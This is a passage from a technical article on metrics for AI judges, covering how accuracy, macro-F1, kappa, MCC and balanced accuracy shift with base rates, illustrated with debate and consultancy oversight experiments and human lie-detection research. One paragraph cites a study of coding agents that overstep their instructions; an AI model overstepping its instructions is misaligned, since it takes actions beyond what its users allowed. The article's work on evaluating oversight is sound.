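| | Consultancy | 86% | 95% | 39% | 80% | 67% |
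| | Debate | 79% | 95% | 67% | 88% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Answer-only | 77% | 95% | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| | Consultancy | 77% | 93% | 58% | 82% | 76% |
| | Debate | 78% | 95% | 58% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Answer-only | 63% | 79% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| | Debate | 73% | 88% | 57% | 78% | 73% |

Every format reused the same answers except in the Gemini pairing, where Elasky and colleagues note that the consultancy run did not always match the answer-only run. The published scores and verdict changes are consistent only if 81 of the 120 answers were correct in answer-only judging, compared with 75 in consultancy and debate. With those counts, the break-even share between answer-only judging and consultancy is about 35%, whereas assuming 75 correct answers throughout would give 45%.

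This mismatch also hid part of the accuracy gain. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher under consultancy, even though that run had a smaller share of correct answers, which this judge handles best. With the share held at 62.5% in both runs, the gain would have been 6.3 points. Slightly more than half of that comes from higher balanced accuracy and the rest from greater leniency. Unlike the Opus judge, Gemini 3 Flash seems to have benefited from one-sided advocacy. This is less certain because the two runs used different answers, which may also have differed in difficulty.

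In the two larger code pairings, consultancy (one-sided advocacy) hardly changed the acceptance rate. It switched 58 of Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts to acceptance and 57 to rejection. For gpt-oss-20B, the counts were 41 and 47. Both judges already accepted about 95% of correct answers without any argument, so their TPR had little room to rise. Leniency therefore explains little of the change in accuracy, which rose 2 points for Qwen and fell 1 point for gpt-oss, so consultancy does not always inflate accuracy.

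Like consultancy, debate can inflate accuracy. In the weakest pairing, full debate raised accuracy from 74.9% under answer-only judging to 77.6%, while balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 73.2% to 72.8%. Accuracy rose because the judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted more answers overall, both correct and incorrect, and 65% of the answers were correct. With this shift, debate raises accuracy only when more than 52% of the answers are correct. If 30% had been correct, it would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

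The later speeches caused most of this leniency. Compared with the version that stopped after the critic's opening statement, full debate moved 104 verdicts to acceptance and 28 to rejection. TPR rose by 6 points and TNR fell by 11, but accuracy only went from 77.4% to 77.6%. The break-even share for that change was 65%, almost exactly the share correct in the pool. The extra speeches changed more than one verdict in eight, but a researcher looking only at accuracy would have concluded that they did nothing.

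### Improvements that accuracy hides

When nearly all the answers are correct, a judge can get much better at catching the wrong ones while its accuracy barely changes. Suppose 95% of 2,000 answers are correct, and a new protocol lowers TPR from 0.98 to 0.96 while raising TNR from 0.25 to 0.60. The judge now catches 60 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 25, but it also rejects 38 more correct answers, so accuracy falls slightly, from 94.35% to 94.2%.

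| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 1,862 of 1,900 | 25 of 100 | 1,887 | 94.4% |
| New protocol | 1,824 of 1,900 | 60 of 100 | 1,884 | 94.2% |

The judge now catches 35 more wrong answers but also rejects 38 more correct ones, so accuracy falls slightly. In a pool split evenly between correct and wrong answers, the same change in error rates would have raised accuracy from 61.5% to 78%. The change lowers accuracy only when more than 94.6% of the answers are correct, and in this pool 95% are.

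Accepting 35 fewer wrong answers may well justify rejecting 38 correct ones if the verdicts are rewards for training a model, but perhaps not if each rejected answer takes an hour of an expert's time.

The break-even formula works for two judges as well as for two protocols. On the mostly valid code feedback collected by Jain and colleagues, the strict Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than a typical lenient judge. It would have been more accurate if fewer than 70% of the items, the break-even share for the two judges, had been valid. Their accuracy ranking therefore depends as much on the models that wrote the feedback as on the judges.

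Accuracy more often hides part of an improvement than all of it. In the larger Qwen pairing, debate raised TNR by 28 points over consultancy with almost no change in TPR. Balanced accuracy rose by 14 points, but accuracy rose by only 7 because wrong answers made up about a quarter of the pool. The same weighting made consultancy look good with Opus.

### The same problem in human lie detection

Psychologists who study lie detection met this problem before anyone used language models as judges. In a typical experiment, people hear statements and say which are honest. If "honest" counts as acceptance, accuracy on truths is a TPR and accuracy on lies is a TNR. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine describes a robust pattern called the veracity effect, in which people judge truths more accurately than lies. He traces it to truth bias, a tendency to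 believe others whether or not they are honest.

Levine concludes that accuracy measured with one mix of truths and lies does not carry over to another. He and his colleague Hee Sun Park turned this into the Park–Levine probability model, which predicts overall accuracy as accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. This is the same accuracy formula as before, with honest statements in place of correct answers. For truth-biased judges, the model predicts that accuracy rises linearly with the share of honest statements.

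*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues) tested this prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Each experiment varied the mix of truths and lies and found the predicted linear increase in accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.61. The increase appeared both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. The test matters because the formula is certain to hold only within a single set of verdicts. Using it to predict accuracy on a new mix assumes that people keep judging truths and lies as they did before, and they might have become suspicious after hearing many lies.

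Suspicion acts like a stricter verdict threshold. In an early experiment, Levine and a colleague tried to make participants more accurate by warning them that they might hear lies, which reduced truth bias but did not remove it. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) explains that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies. These changes average out because lie-detection experiments usually contain equal numbers of truths and lies, a convention that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits in a reanalysis of an influential review of the field. In everyday life, where most statements are honest, equally strong suspicion would make people less accurate. Levine therefore thinks that trust works well where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm, and that suspicion helps where lies are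 frequent or damaging.

Another of Levine's findings, which he calls the probing effect, more closely resembles the effect of one-sided advocacy. People who hear a speaker being questioned are more likely to believe that speaker than people who hear the same answer without the questions, but they are no more accurate. Several consultancy experiments let the judge question the advisor, so a similar effect could raise acceptance in them, although nobody has shown that it does. Levine adds that well-chosen questions can improve accuracy, which fits the story-reading experiments in which judges lost when they failed to extract a key piece of evidence.

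Language models that judge human honesty can be biased towards belief or disbelief. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models were less inclined to believe statements than other models, but more inclined than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and poorly on lies. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found that its bias depended on the setting. It leaned towards belief when people talked about their friends, and its accuracy was also highest there, at 57.7%.

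In one study reported by MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, an AI model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. On an even mix, these rates give an accuracy of 53%, close to the human average of about 54%, even though people err in the opposite direction. At the same rates, accuracy would be 26% if 90% of the statements were honest and 79% if 90% were lies.

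## Do macro-F1 and agreement scores solve the problem?

When most answers are correct, a judge can raise its accuracy just by accepting more answers. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 to avoid this problem, and many other researchers report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A judge that accepts everything scores low on both metrics. But both still depend on the share of answers that are correct, and a more lenient judge can score higher on either without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

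### From F1 to macro-F1

F1 combines precision and recall. For the verdict "correct", precision is the fraction of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall is another name for the TPR. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is never above their ordinary average and lies closer to the lower value. In counts, it is

F1 for "correct" = 2 × correct answers accepted / (correct answers + accepted answers)

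The example judge in the first section evaluated 100 answers, 70 of them correct. It accepted 72 answers, 63 of them correct, so its F1 is 126/142, or 0.89.

The F1 formula leaves out the wrong answers that the judge rejects. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that accepts 90 correct cases, misses 10 and wrongly accepts 10 others. When they raise the number of correctly rejected cases from 0 to 10,000, the TNR rises from 0 to 99.9%, but F1 stays at 0.90.

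F1 also depends on which verdict counts as positive. In another of their examples, adapted to a judge, 950 of 1,000 answers are correct. The judge accepts 930 of these and rejects 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so its F1 is 0.98 when "correct" is the positive verdict and 0.73 when "incorrect" is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that researchers have used F1 to evaluate classifiers that label tumors benign or malignant, where both kinds of error are serious.

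Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "correct" and its counterpart:

F1 for "incorrect" = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (wrong answers + rejected answers)

For the judge in the first section, this second score is 42/58, or 0.72, so its macro-F1 is 0.81.

### What macro-F1 gets right

Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 partly because the share of correct answers varies between their settings. They also argue that accuracy would reward a judge for defaulting to one verdict.

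A judge that accepts every answer scores lower on macro-F1 than on accuracy. If s is the share of answers that are correct, the judge's F1 is 2s/(1 + s) for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is s/(1 + s). On the contest-programming pool, where 73.7% of answers are correct, its macro-F1 is 0.42 and its accuracy is 0.74. Its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5 on any pool.

When Opus 4.5 judged answers by Opus 4.6, one-sided advocacy raised its accuracy by 7 points, mostly by making it more lenient, but its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.621 to 0.615. F1 for "correct" rose from 0.68 to 0.79, while F1 for "incorrect" fell from 0.56 to 0.44 because the judge rejected only 14 of the 47 wrong answers, down from 28.

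The separate F1 scores also show which class improved more. In the three pairings where debate beat consultancy, Elasky and colleagues found that F1 for "incorrect" rose by 21 to 25 points and F1 for "correct" by only 4 to 7.

### Macro-F1 still depends on the share correct

The macro-F1 scores below are what the same Opus judge would get on pools with different shares of correct answers if its TPR and TNR did not change.

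| | 30% correct | 50% correct | 60.5% correct (actual pool) | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.511 |
| Consultancy | 0.493 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.649 |
| Debate | 0.666 | 0.746 | 0.773 | 0.805 |

Debate comes out ahead on every pool shown. Consultancy lowers macro-F1 by 10 points on the first pool and raises it by 14 on the last. It breaks even on macro-F1 when about 62% of the answers are correct, compared with 49% for accuracy. The actual pool falls between the two, so consultancy did not raise macro-F1 here, but it would have if slightly more of the answers had been correct.

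A judge that accepts answers at random illustrates the reason. On a pool with 73.7% correct answers, its macro-F1 is 0.42 if it accepts everything and 0.47 if it accepts half. Its score peaks at exactly 0.50 when it accepts 73.7% of the answers. Macro-F1 therefore favors an acceptance rate close to the share correct. On the pool with 90% correct answers, the Opus judge would accept 63% of answers without an argument and 93% under consultancy, which is much closer to the true share.

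The same effect appears on a small scale in the weakest pairing. Compared with answer-only judging, full debate made Qwen3-4B more lenient but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, yet its macro-F1, calculated from the published rates, rose by about a point.

Because these scores depend on the pool, they are also hard to compare across experiments. A judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 60% has a macro-F1 of 0.77 when half of the answers are correct, 0.80 when 74% are, and 0.67 when 97% are. In the last case, 2,000 answers would include only 60 wrong ones. The judge would reject 36 of these but also 97 of the 1,940 correct answers, so almost three in four of its rejections would be mistakes.

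A lower macro-F1 is useful to know about if someone plans to act on the judge's rejections, but it doesn't mean that the judge has become worse at its task. A fall from 0.80 to 0.67 between two studies could come from a weaker judge or from a stronger model writing the answers.

Macro-F1 is a fairer basis for comparing protocols when they all judge the same set of answers, as they mostly did within each pairing in Elasky and colleagues' study. The share of correct answers is then the same for every protocol, so it can't cause differences in their scores. A change in the judge's leniency still can, so the TPR and TNR are also needed.

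### Two formulas share the name

Some researchers use the name macro-F1 for a different formula. They average the two precisions, average the two recalls, and take the harmonic mean of those two averages.

The two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions. For the Opus judge, consultancy scores half a point lower than answer-only judging if we average the F1 scores, but 6 points higher (0.684 compared with 0.622) if we average precision and recall first. Under consultancy, the judge rejected only 17 answers and was right about 14 of them. When we average precision and recall first, this high precision makes up for the 33 wrong answers that the judge accepted.

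In extreme cases, the formulas differ by almost 0.5. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 10 of the correct ones and rejects everything else. The average of its F1 scores is 0.02, but the alternative formula gives 0.51. A paper that reports macro-F1 should therefore state how it calculated the score.

### Choosing a threshold to maximize F1

If a judge gives a probability that each answer is correct, researchers can choose the threshold above which an answer counts as correct. Lipton and colleagues worked out which threshold maximizes F1 when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers rated 70% likely to be correct are correct 70% of the time.

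The result follows from the formula above. Accepting one more answer with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1 and can never be above 0.5. To maximize F1, a judge whose best F1 is 0.90 should accept an answer that is only 45% likely to be correct, and a judge with no information should accept everything.

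The threshold also depends on the other answers in the pool. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive. The F1-maximizing rule accepts it if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the rule rejects it, because the best F1 is about 2/3 and the rule accepts only items with a probability above half of that, or about 1/3.

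Maximizing macro-F1 can require a stricter judge. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge achieves its best macro-F1 by accepting 90% of the correct answers and rejecting 70% of the wrong ones. It accepts 75 answers, and its F1 scores are 0.9 for "correct" and 0.7 for "incorrect". If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it changes F1 for "correct" by about (2p − 0.9)/150, and rejecting it changes F1 for "incorrect" by about (2(1 − p) − 0.7)/50. These changes are equal at p = 0.6, so this judge should accept an answer only if p is at least 0.6.

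Lipton and colleagues study a different macro-F1, averaged over many topic labels, such as the 26,853 used to index medical articles. Their conclusions about it therefore don't carry over directly to a judge's two verdicts.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if each gave the same verdicts as before but in random order. With the true labels in place of one rater, the observed agreement is simply the judge's accuracy:

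kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = share correct × acceptance rate + (1 − share correct) × (1 − acceptance rate)

For the judge in the first section, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.28, or 0.588. Its accuracy is 0.84, so kappa is 0.252/0.412, or 0.61. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero, because its accuracy and its chance agreement both equal the share of items that are correct.

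When one verdict dominates, chance agreement is high, so observed agreement can exceed it only slightly. Baygin and colleagues show this with two sets of 100 verdicts that have the same accuracy.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool | 40 of 46 | 45 of 54 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Skewed pool | 80 of 85 | 5 of 15 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |

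They attribute the lower kappa to the skewed totals and caution that it does not indicate worse raters. But when the task is judging answers, the judge in the lower row does perform worse, because it accepts 10 of 15 wrong answers. If the judge in the upper row kept its TPR and TNR on the skewed pool, its kappa would be 0.57. So about 0.13 of the 0.38 drop in kappa comes from the pool and 0.25 from the judge.

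Another of their examples holds TPR at 80% and TNR at 90% and changes only the share of positive cases. Kappa falls from 0.70 when half of the cases are positive to 0.014 when one in a thousand is.

The table shows how much this matters for rankings. It gives scores for the code-feedback judges that Jain and colleagues studied, both on the original, mostly valid pool and on a pool split evenly between valid and invalid items, with each judge's TPR and TNR unchanged.

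| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Macro-F1, even pool | Kappa, even pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 92.5% | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| At the typical limits | 90.7% | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Panel of 14, four votes reject | 90.7% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa rank the judge that accepts everything last. But they rank the strict Gemini 2.5 Pro third on the actual pool, where most feedback is valid, and first on the evenly split one. Someone who used either metric to select a judge on the actual pool would choose the panel, which might be the wrong choice for a pool with more errors.

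### Raw and corrected agreement in large studies

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judge models that chose the better of two responses, using about 541,000 judgments across three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons labeled by human experts, raw agreement averaged 38.6 points higher than kappa. The gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, scored 0.849 on raw agreement but only 0.511 on kappa.

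Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure because raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate. However, the correction for chance explains only part of the gap between the two figures on MT-Bench, which allows three labels (either response or a tie). With the paper's chance agreement of one third, a raw agreement of 0.849 would become a kappa of 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans labeled as ties, whereas kappa seems to include them.

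With two labels, chance agreement is 50% when the labels are evenly split and higher when the judge and the humans favor the same label. The paper also suggests that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but in this case they lower it.

On an evenly split pool with two verdicts, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the gap between accuracy and kappa equals the judge's error rate. The RewardBench results come close to this because Norman and colleagues randomized which response came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 4.4% and a gap of 5.9 points, while Qwen 3 8B had an error rate of 17.1% and a gap of 21.3 points. In such cases, kappa adds little information because it mostly rescales accuracy.

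Without the randomization, the benchmark's usual loader would have put the better response first every time, and kappa would have been zero for every judge. Kappa is also zero for a judge that grades single answers when every answer in the pool is correct, because the judge's accuracy and chance agreement both equal its acceptance rate.

Judge rankings also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The benchmarks differ in what they test as well as in their labels, so the drop doesn't show that kappa itself is unstable. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs, but it favored one position in about 69% of comparisons even though each pair appeared in both orders.

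*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to the one here, judging whether answers to 400 trivia questions were correct. It compared the verdicts of 11 language models and two text-matching rules with human labels. Llama-3 8B agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.59. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave estimates of the share of answers a model got right that were off by more than 10 percentage points.

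Their chance-corrected score is Scott's pi, which they adopted after using kappa in an earlier version. To calculate chance agreement, kappa uses the judge's and the humans' separate acceptance rates, while Scott's pi uses the average of the two rates for both the judge and the humans. Kappa therefore penalizes a judge less for accepting more answers than humans do. On a pool with 73.7% correct answers, a judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero and a Scott's pi of −0.15.

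High agreement matters less if the purpose is to rank models. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models had a 0.98 correlation with the human ranking. A judge that is too lenient or too strict by a similar amount for every model can still put them in the right order.

### When one verdict is rare

Several recent papers treat low kappa scores on skewed data as a statistical artifact. *AdversaBench* (2026), which asks judges whether a response violates a rule, notes that kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates. Feinstein and Cicchetti named this pattern the high-agreement, low-kappa paradox in 1990. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa because almost every label in some safety tests is "no".

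*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, measured Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the low scores mainly to the rarity of those violations.

Rarity can shrink kappa towards zero but cannot make it negative, because kappa has the same sign as TPR minus FPR. A negative value means that, in this sample, the judge flagged violations at a lower rate than harmless behavior. With so few violations, that could easily be due to chance, but the high raw agreement is no evidence that the judge can spot them.

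Some researchers respond by replacing kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because the paper's validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it ranks judges exactly as accuracy does. Unlike kappa's, AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as one verdict becomes dominant.

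PABAK and AC1 may be reasonable for checking whether human annotators agree, but they protect poorly against a lenient judge. Both avoid the paradox by not penalizing a judge that defaults to the common verdict. On the code-feedback pool, a judge that accepts everything would score 0.85 on PABAK and 0.92 on AC1.

### The same verdicts under seven scores

Language-processing competitions often adopt one of these metrics without arguing convincingly for it. The Opus verdicts show how much the choice can matter. The table adds the Matthews correlation (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. It also gives the scores of a judge that accepts all 119 answers.

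| | Answer-only | Consultancy | Debate | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.807 | 0.605 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 scores) | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.377 |
| Macro-F1 (from average precision and recall) | 0.622 | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.377 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.562 | 0.000 |
| Scott's pi | 0.241 | 0.231 | 0.546 | −0.246 |
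| MCC | 0.244 | 0.358 | 0.613 | undefined |

Debate scores highest on every metric, but the measured effect of consultancy ranges from a loss of 1 point on Scott's pi to a gain of 11 points on MCC. Kappa rises while Scott's pi falls only because they treat the judge's higher acceptance rate differently.

MCC equals TPR minus FPR, multiplied by a factor that depends on the acceptance rate and the share of answers that are correct. Consultancy barely changed TPR minus FPR, but the higher acceptance rate raised the factor from 0.98 to 1.40. Almost all of the gain in MCC therefore comes from the judge accepting more answers. Of the seven scores, only balanced accuracy depends on TPR and TNR alone.

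## What does balanced accuracy fix, and what does it miss?

Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa, balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of answers that are correct. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that it suits the way developers mostly use judges, which is to compare models. Developers can use it to work out how much of a true difference between two models will show up in the judge's verdicts.

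### How a judge shrinks differences

Suppose model 1 answers a share s of the questions correctly and model 2 answers s + d correctly. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, it accepts these shares of their answers:

model 1: s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

model 2: (s + d) × TPR + (1 − s − d) × FPR

When we subtract the first line from the second, every term with s cancels:

measured difference = d × (TPR − FPR) = J × d

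J is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. The example judge in the first section had a J of 0.6, so it shrank a true gap of 70 points to 42. A J of 1 would have left the gap unchanged, and a negative J would have reversed the models' ranking.

Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because people find its scale from 0 to 1 more familiar.

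As a judge on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 4.5 had a J of 0.25 without argument, 0.26 after one-sided advocacy and 0.52 after debate. If its error rates were the same for two other models whose true scores were 10 points apart, their judged scores would differ by about 2.5, 2.6 and 5.2 points respectively.

J stays the same under label shift, but may not when the questions change. If a researcher switches to harder questions, the share of correct answers changes, but so do the answers themselves. In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, who work on medical images, draw a similar distinction between sampling by label and sampling by features.

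*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of harder questions by having 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. On harder problems, TPR fell steadily, while TNR showed no clear trend. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems. The judge had produced a wrong solution of its own in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. A harder benchmark can therefore lower a judge's balanced accuracy, even though the class mix has no direct effect on it.

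### Two choices between judges

Collot and colleagues give two examples from proprietary data, each with 1,000 labeled responses and its own pair of judges, A and B. Here a "positive" is a response that the judge flags as a violation, the reverse of the usage so far. This doesn't change J, because reversing the labels only swaps TPR and TNR. The table gives each judge's counts and the resulting scores.

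| Violations in the set | Judge | Violations flagged | Other responses flagged | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 84.7% | 0.68 | 80.7% | 0.61 |
| 8.3% | B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 89.5% | 0.71 | 74.6% | 0.49 |
| 20% | A | 50 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 83.0% | 0.64 | 61.3% | 0.23 |
| 20% | B | 40 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 84.0% | 0.62 | 60.0% | 0.20 |

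On the set with 8.3% violations, judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but wrongly flags 64 more harmless responses. Judge B has higher accuracy, which counts these errors equally, and higher macro-F1. Judge A has higher balanced accuracy because 16 violations are 19% of all violations, while 64 harmless responses are only 7% of the harmless ones. If two models had true violation rates of 8% and 12%, the measured gap would be about 2.5 points with judge A and about 2.0 with judge B. Judge A would also have higher accuracy if more than about 27% of responses were violations.

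The two judges compared on the set with 20% violations are much closer. Judge B never flags a harmless response but misses four in five violations. Judge A catches slightly more violations but wrongly flags 20 harmless responses. B scores one point higher on accuracy, while A scores higher on balanced accuracy by about the same amount.

### A simulated test

To test the argument on a larger scale, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each scenario had three judges, with TPR and FPR drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They scored each judge on a separate labeled set, chose the one with the highest score on a given metric, and checked whether it was the best judge.

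| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Choosing a judge by accuracy lost twice as much ranking quality as choosing one by balanced accuracy. When only 0.5–5% of the labeled responses were violations, the loss from using accuracy was more than double that on a roughly balanced set, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Labeling more than about 1,000 to 2,000 responses brought little improvement for any metric.

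These figures probably overstate how much the metric matters in practice. Because the simulation drew TPR and FPR independently from the same range, half of its judges had a negative J and were worse than chance. In three out of every eight scenarios, only one of the three judges was better than chance, so a metric could do well just by excluding the judges that ranked models backwards.

Accuracy often fails to rank the better judge higher. Suppose 10% of responses are violations, and a judge flags 5% of the violations and 10% of the harmless responses. Its accuracy is 81.5%. A more useful judge that flags 80% of the violations and 30% of the harmless responses has an accuracy of only 71%. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, with 47.5% for the first judge and 75% for the second. However, few developers would be choosing between these two judges.

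The models in the simulation were also easy to tell apart, since two violation rates drawn from that range differ by 16 points on average. Collot and colleagues didn't include the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) among their metrics, although it always has the same sign as J and would have worked equally well for identifying the backwards judges.

### The noise that J leaves out

The average size of a measured difference depends on J, but whether anyone can detect that difference also depends on how much the measured pass rates vary by chance. Pass rates vary more from sample to sample when the judge accepts half of all answers than when it accepts or rejects nearly all of them.

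Suppose a judge rules on n answers from each of two models, both with a share correct close to s and an acceptance rate close to q. If the verdicts are independent, then

average measured difference = J × d

standard error ≈ √(2q(1 − q) / n)

signal over noise ≈ J × d × √(n / (2q(1 − q)))

To connect this to MCC, we can use a formula derived by Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*:

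MCC = J × √(s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q)))

Substituting it into the line above gives

signal over noise ≈ MCC × d × √(n / (2s(1 − s)))

The factor multiplying MCC in the last line depends only on the models and the number of answers. A judge that makes no errors has an MCC of 1, so this factor is its signal-to-noise ratio. For small differences between models, MCC is therefore the fraction of a perfect judge's signal-to-noise ratio that an imperfect judge retains. The imperfect judge needs 1/MCC² times as many verdicts to reach the same precision.

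The next table applies this to the counts published by Collot and colleagues.

| Violations in the set | Judge | J | Share flagged | MCC | Verdicts needed compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | A | 0.61 | 19.6% | 0.427 | 5.5 times |
| 8.3% | B | 0.49 | 11.6% | 0.423 | 5.6 times |
| 20% | A | 0.23 | 7.0% | 0.353 | 8.0 times |
| 20% | B | 0.20 | 4.0% | 0.408 | 6.0 times |

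On the set with 8.3% violations, the two judges are nearly tied. Judge A reports larger differences, but the noise from its many false alarms almost exactly cancels that advantage.

On the set with 20% violations, judge B is better for detecting small differences between models, even though its balanced accuracy is lower. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 18% and 22%, and we want the measured gap to be twice its standard error. That takes 800 responses from each model with a perfect judge, 4,800 with judge B, and about 6,400 with judge A. The measured gap is slightly larger with judge A (0.9 points compared with 0.8), but judge A also flags more responses, which adds enough noise to outweigh the larger gap.

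The set has only 200 violations, too few to be sure which judge is better by either metric. The difference in J is 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.04 if the judges' errors are independent, and the difference in MCC is only slightly larger than its standard error. But the calculation shows that a judge can score higher on balanced accuracy and still need more data to do the job. If both models answer the same questions, their verdicts are likely to be correlated, which reduces the noise and could change the exact ratio.

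### When J is still the better guide

Random variation shrinks as the number of verdicts grows. With enough verdicts, any judge with a positive J will rank two models correctly if it treats both alike. The remaining errors are systematic, and more data doesn't remove them.

The lower a judge's J, the more a systematic error distorts its comparisons. Suppose a judge accepts 2.5 points more of one model's answers than it should, perhaps because of that model's formatting. Since the judge shrinks true differences to J times their size, this error looks the same as a true advantage of 2.5/J points. To score higher, the other model would have to be more than 4 points better if J is 0.6, and more than 12.5 points better if J is 0.2. When verdicts are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, a high J therefore matters more than a high MCC, unless the judge with the higher J also has larger systematic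 errors.

J is also easier to apply across datasets. MCC depends on the share of correct responses, so a score from a labeled set is only useful for planning if the models being compared have a similar share. For the judges on the set with 20% violations, B has the higher MCC when fewer than about 62% of responses are violations, and A does above that. For the other pair, the order changes at about 7%, just below the 8.3% in the labeled set. A developer who expects a different mix can recalculate MCC from TPR, TNR and the expected share.

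### The argument over MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, favored MCC for a different reason. They argued that it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, proposed it as the standard metric for binary classification.

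Chicco and colleagues object to balanced accuracy mainly because it ignores how likely each verdict is to be right. In a version of their example adapted to AI judges, a judge grades 100,010 answers, of which 100,000 are correct. It accepts 90,000 of the correct answers and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. But it also rejects 10,000 correct answers, so fewer than one in a thousand of its rejections is right, and its MCC is only 0.027.

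Chicco and colleagues call balanced accuracy misleading here, which is fair if someone plans to act on the rejections. By the signal-to-noise calculation, this judge would also need about 1,400 times as many verdicts as a perfect judge to compare two models with error rates this low. If one model had an error rate of 0.01% and the other 0.02%, the judge would reject 10.008% of the first model's answers and 10.016% of the second's.

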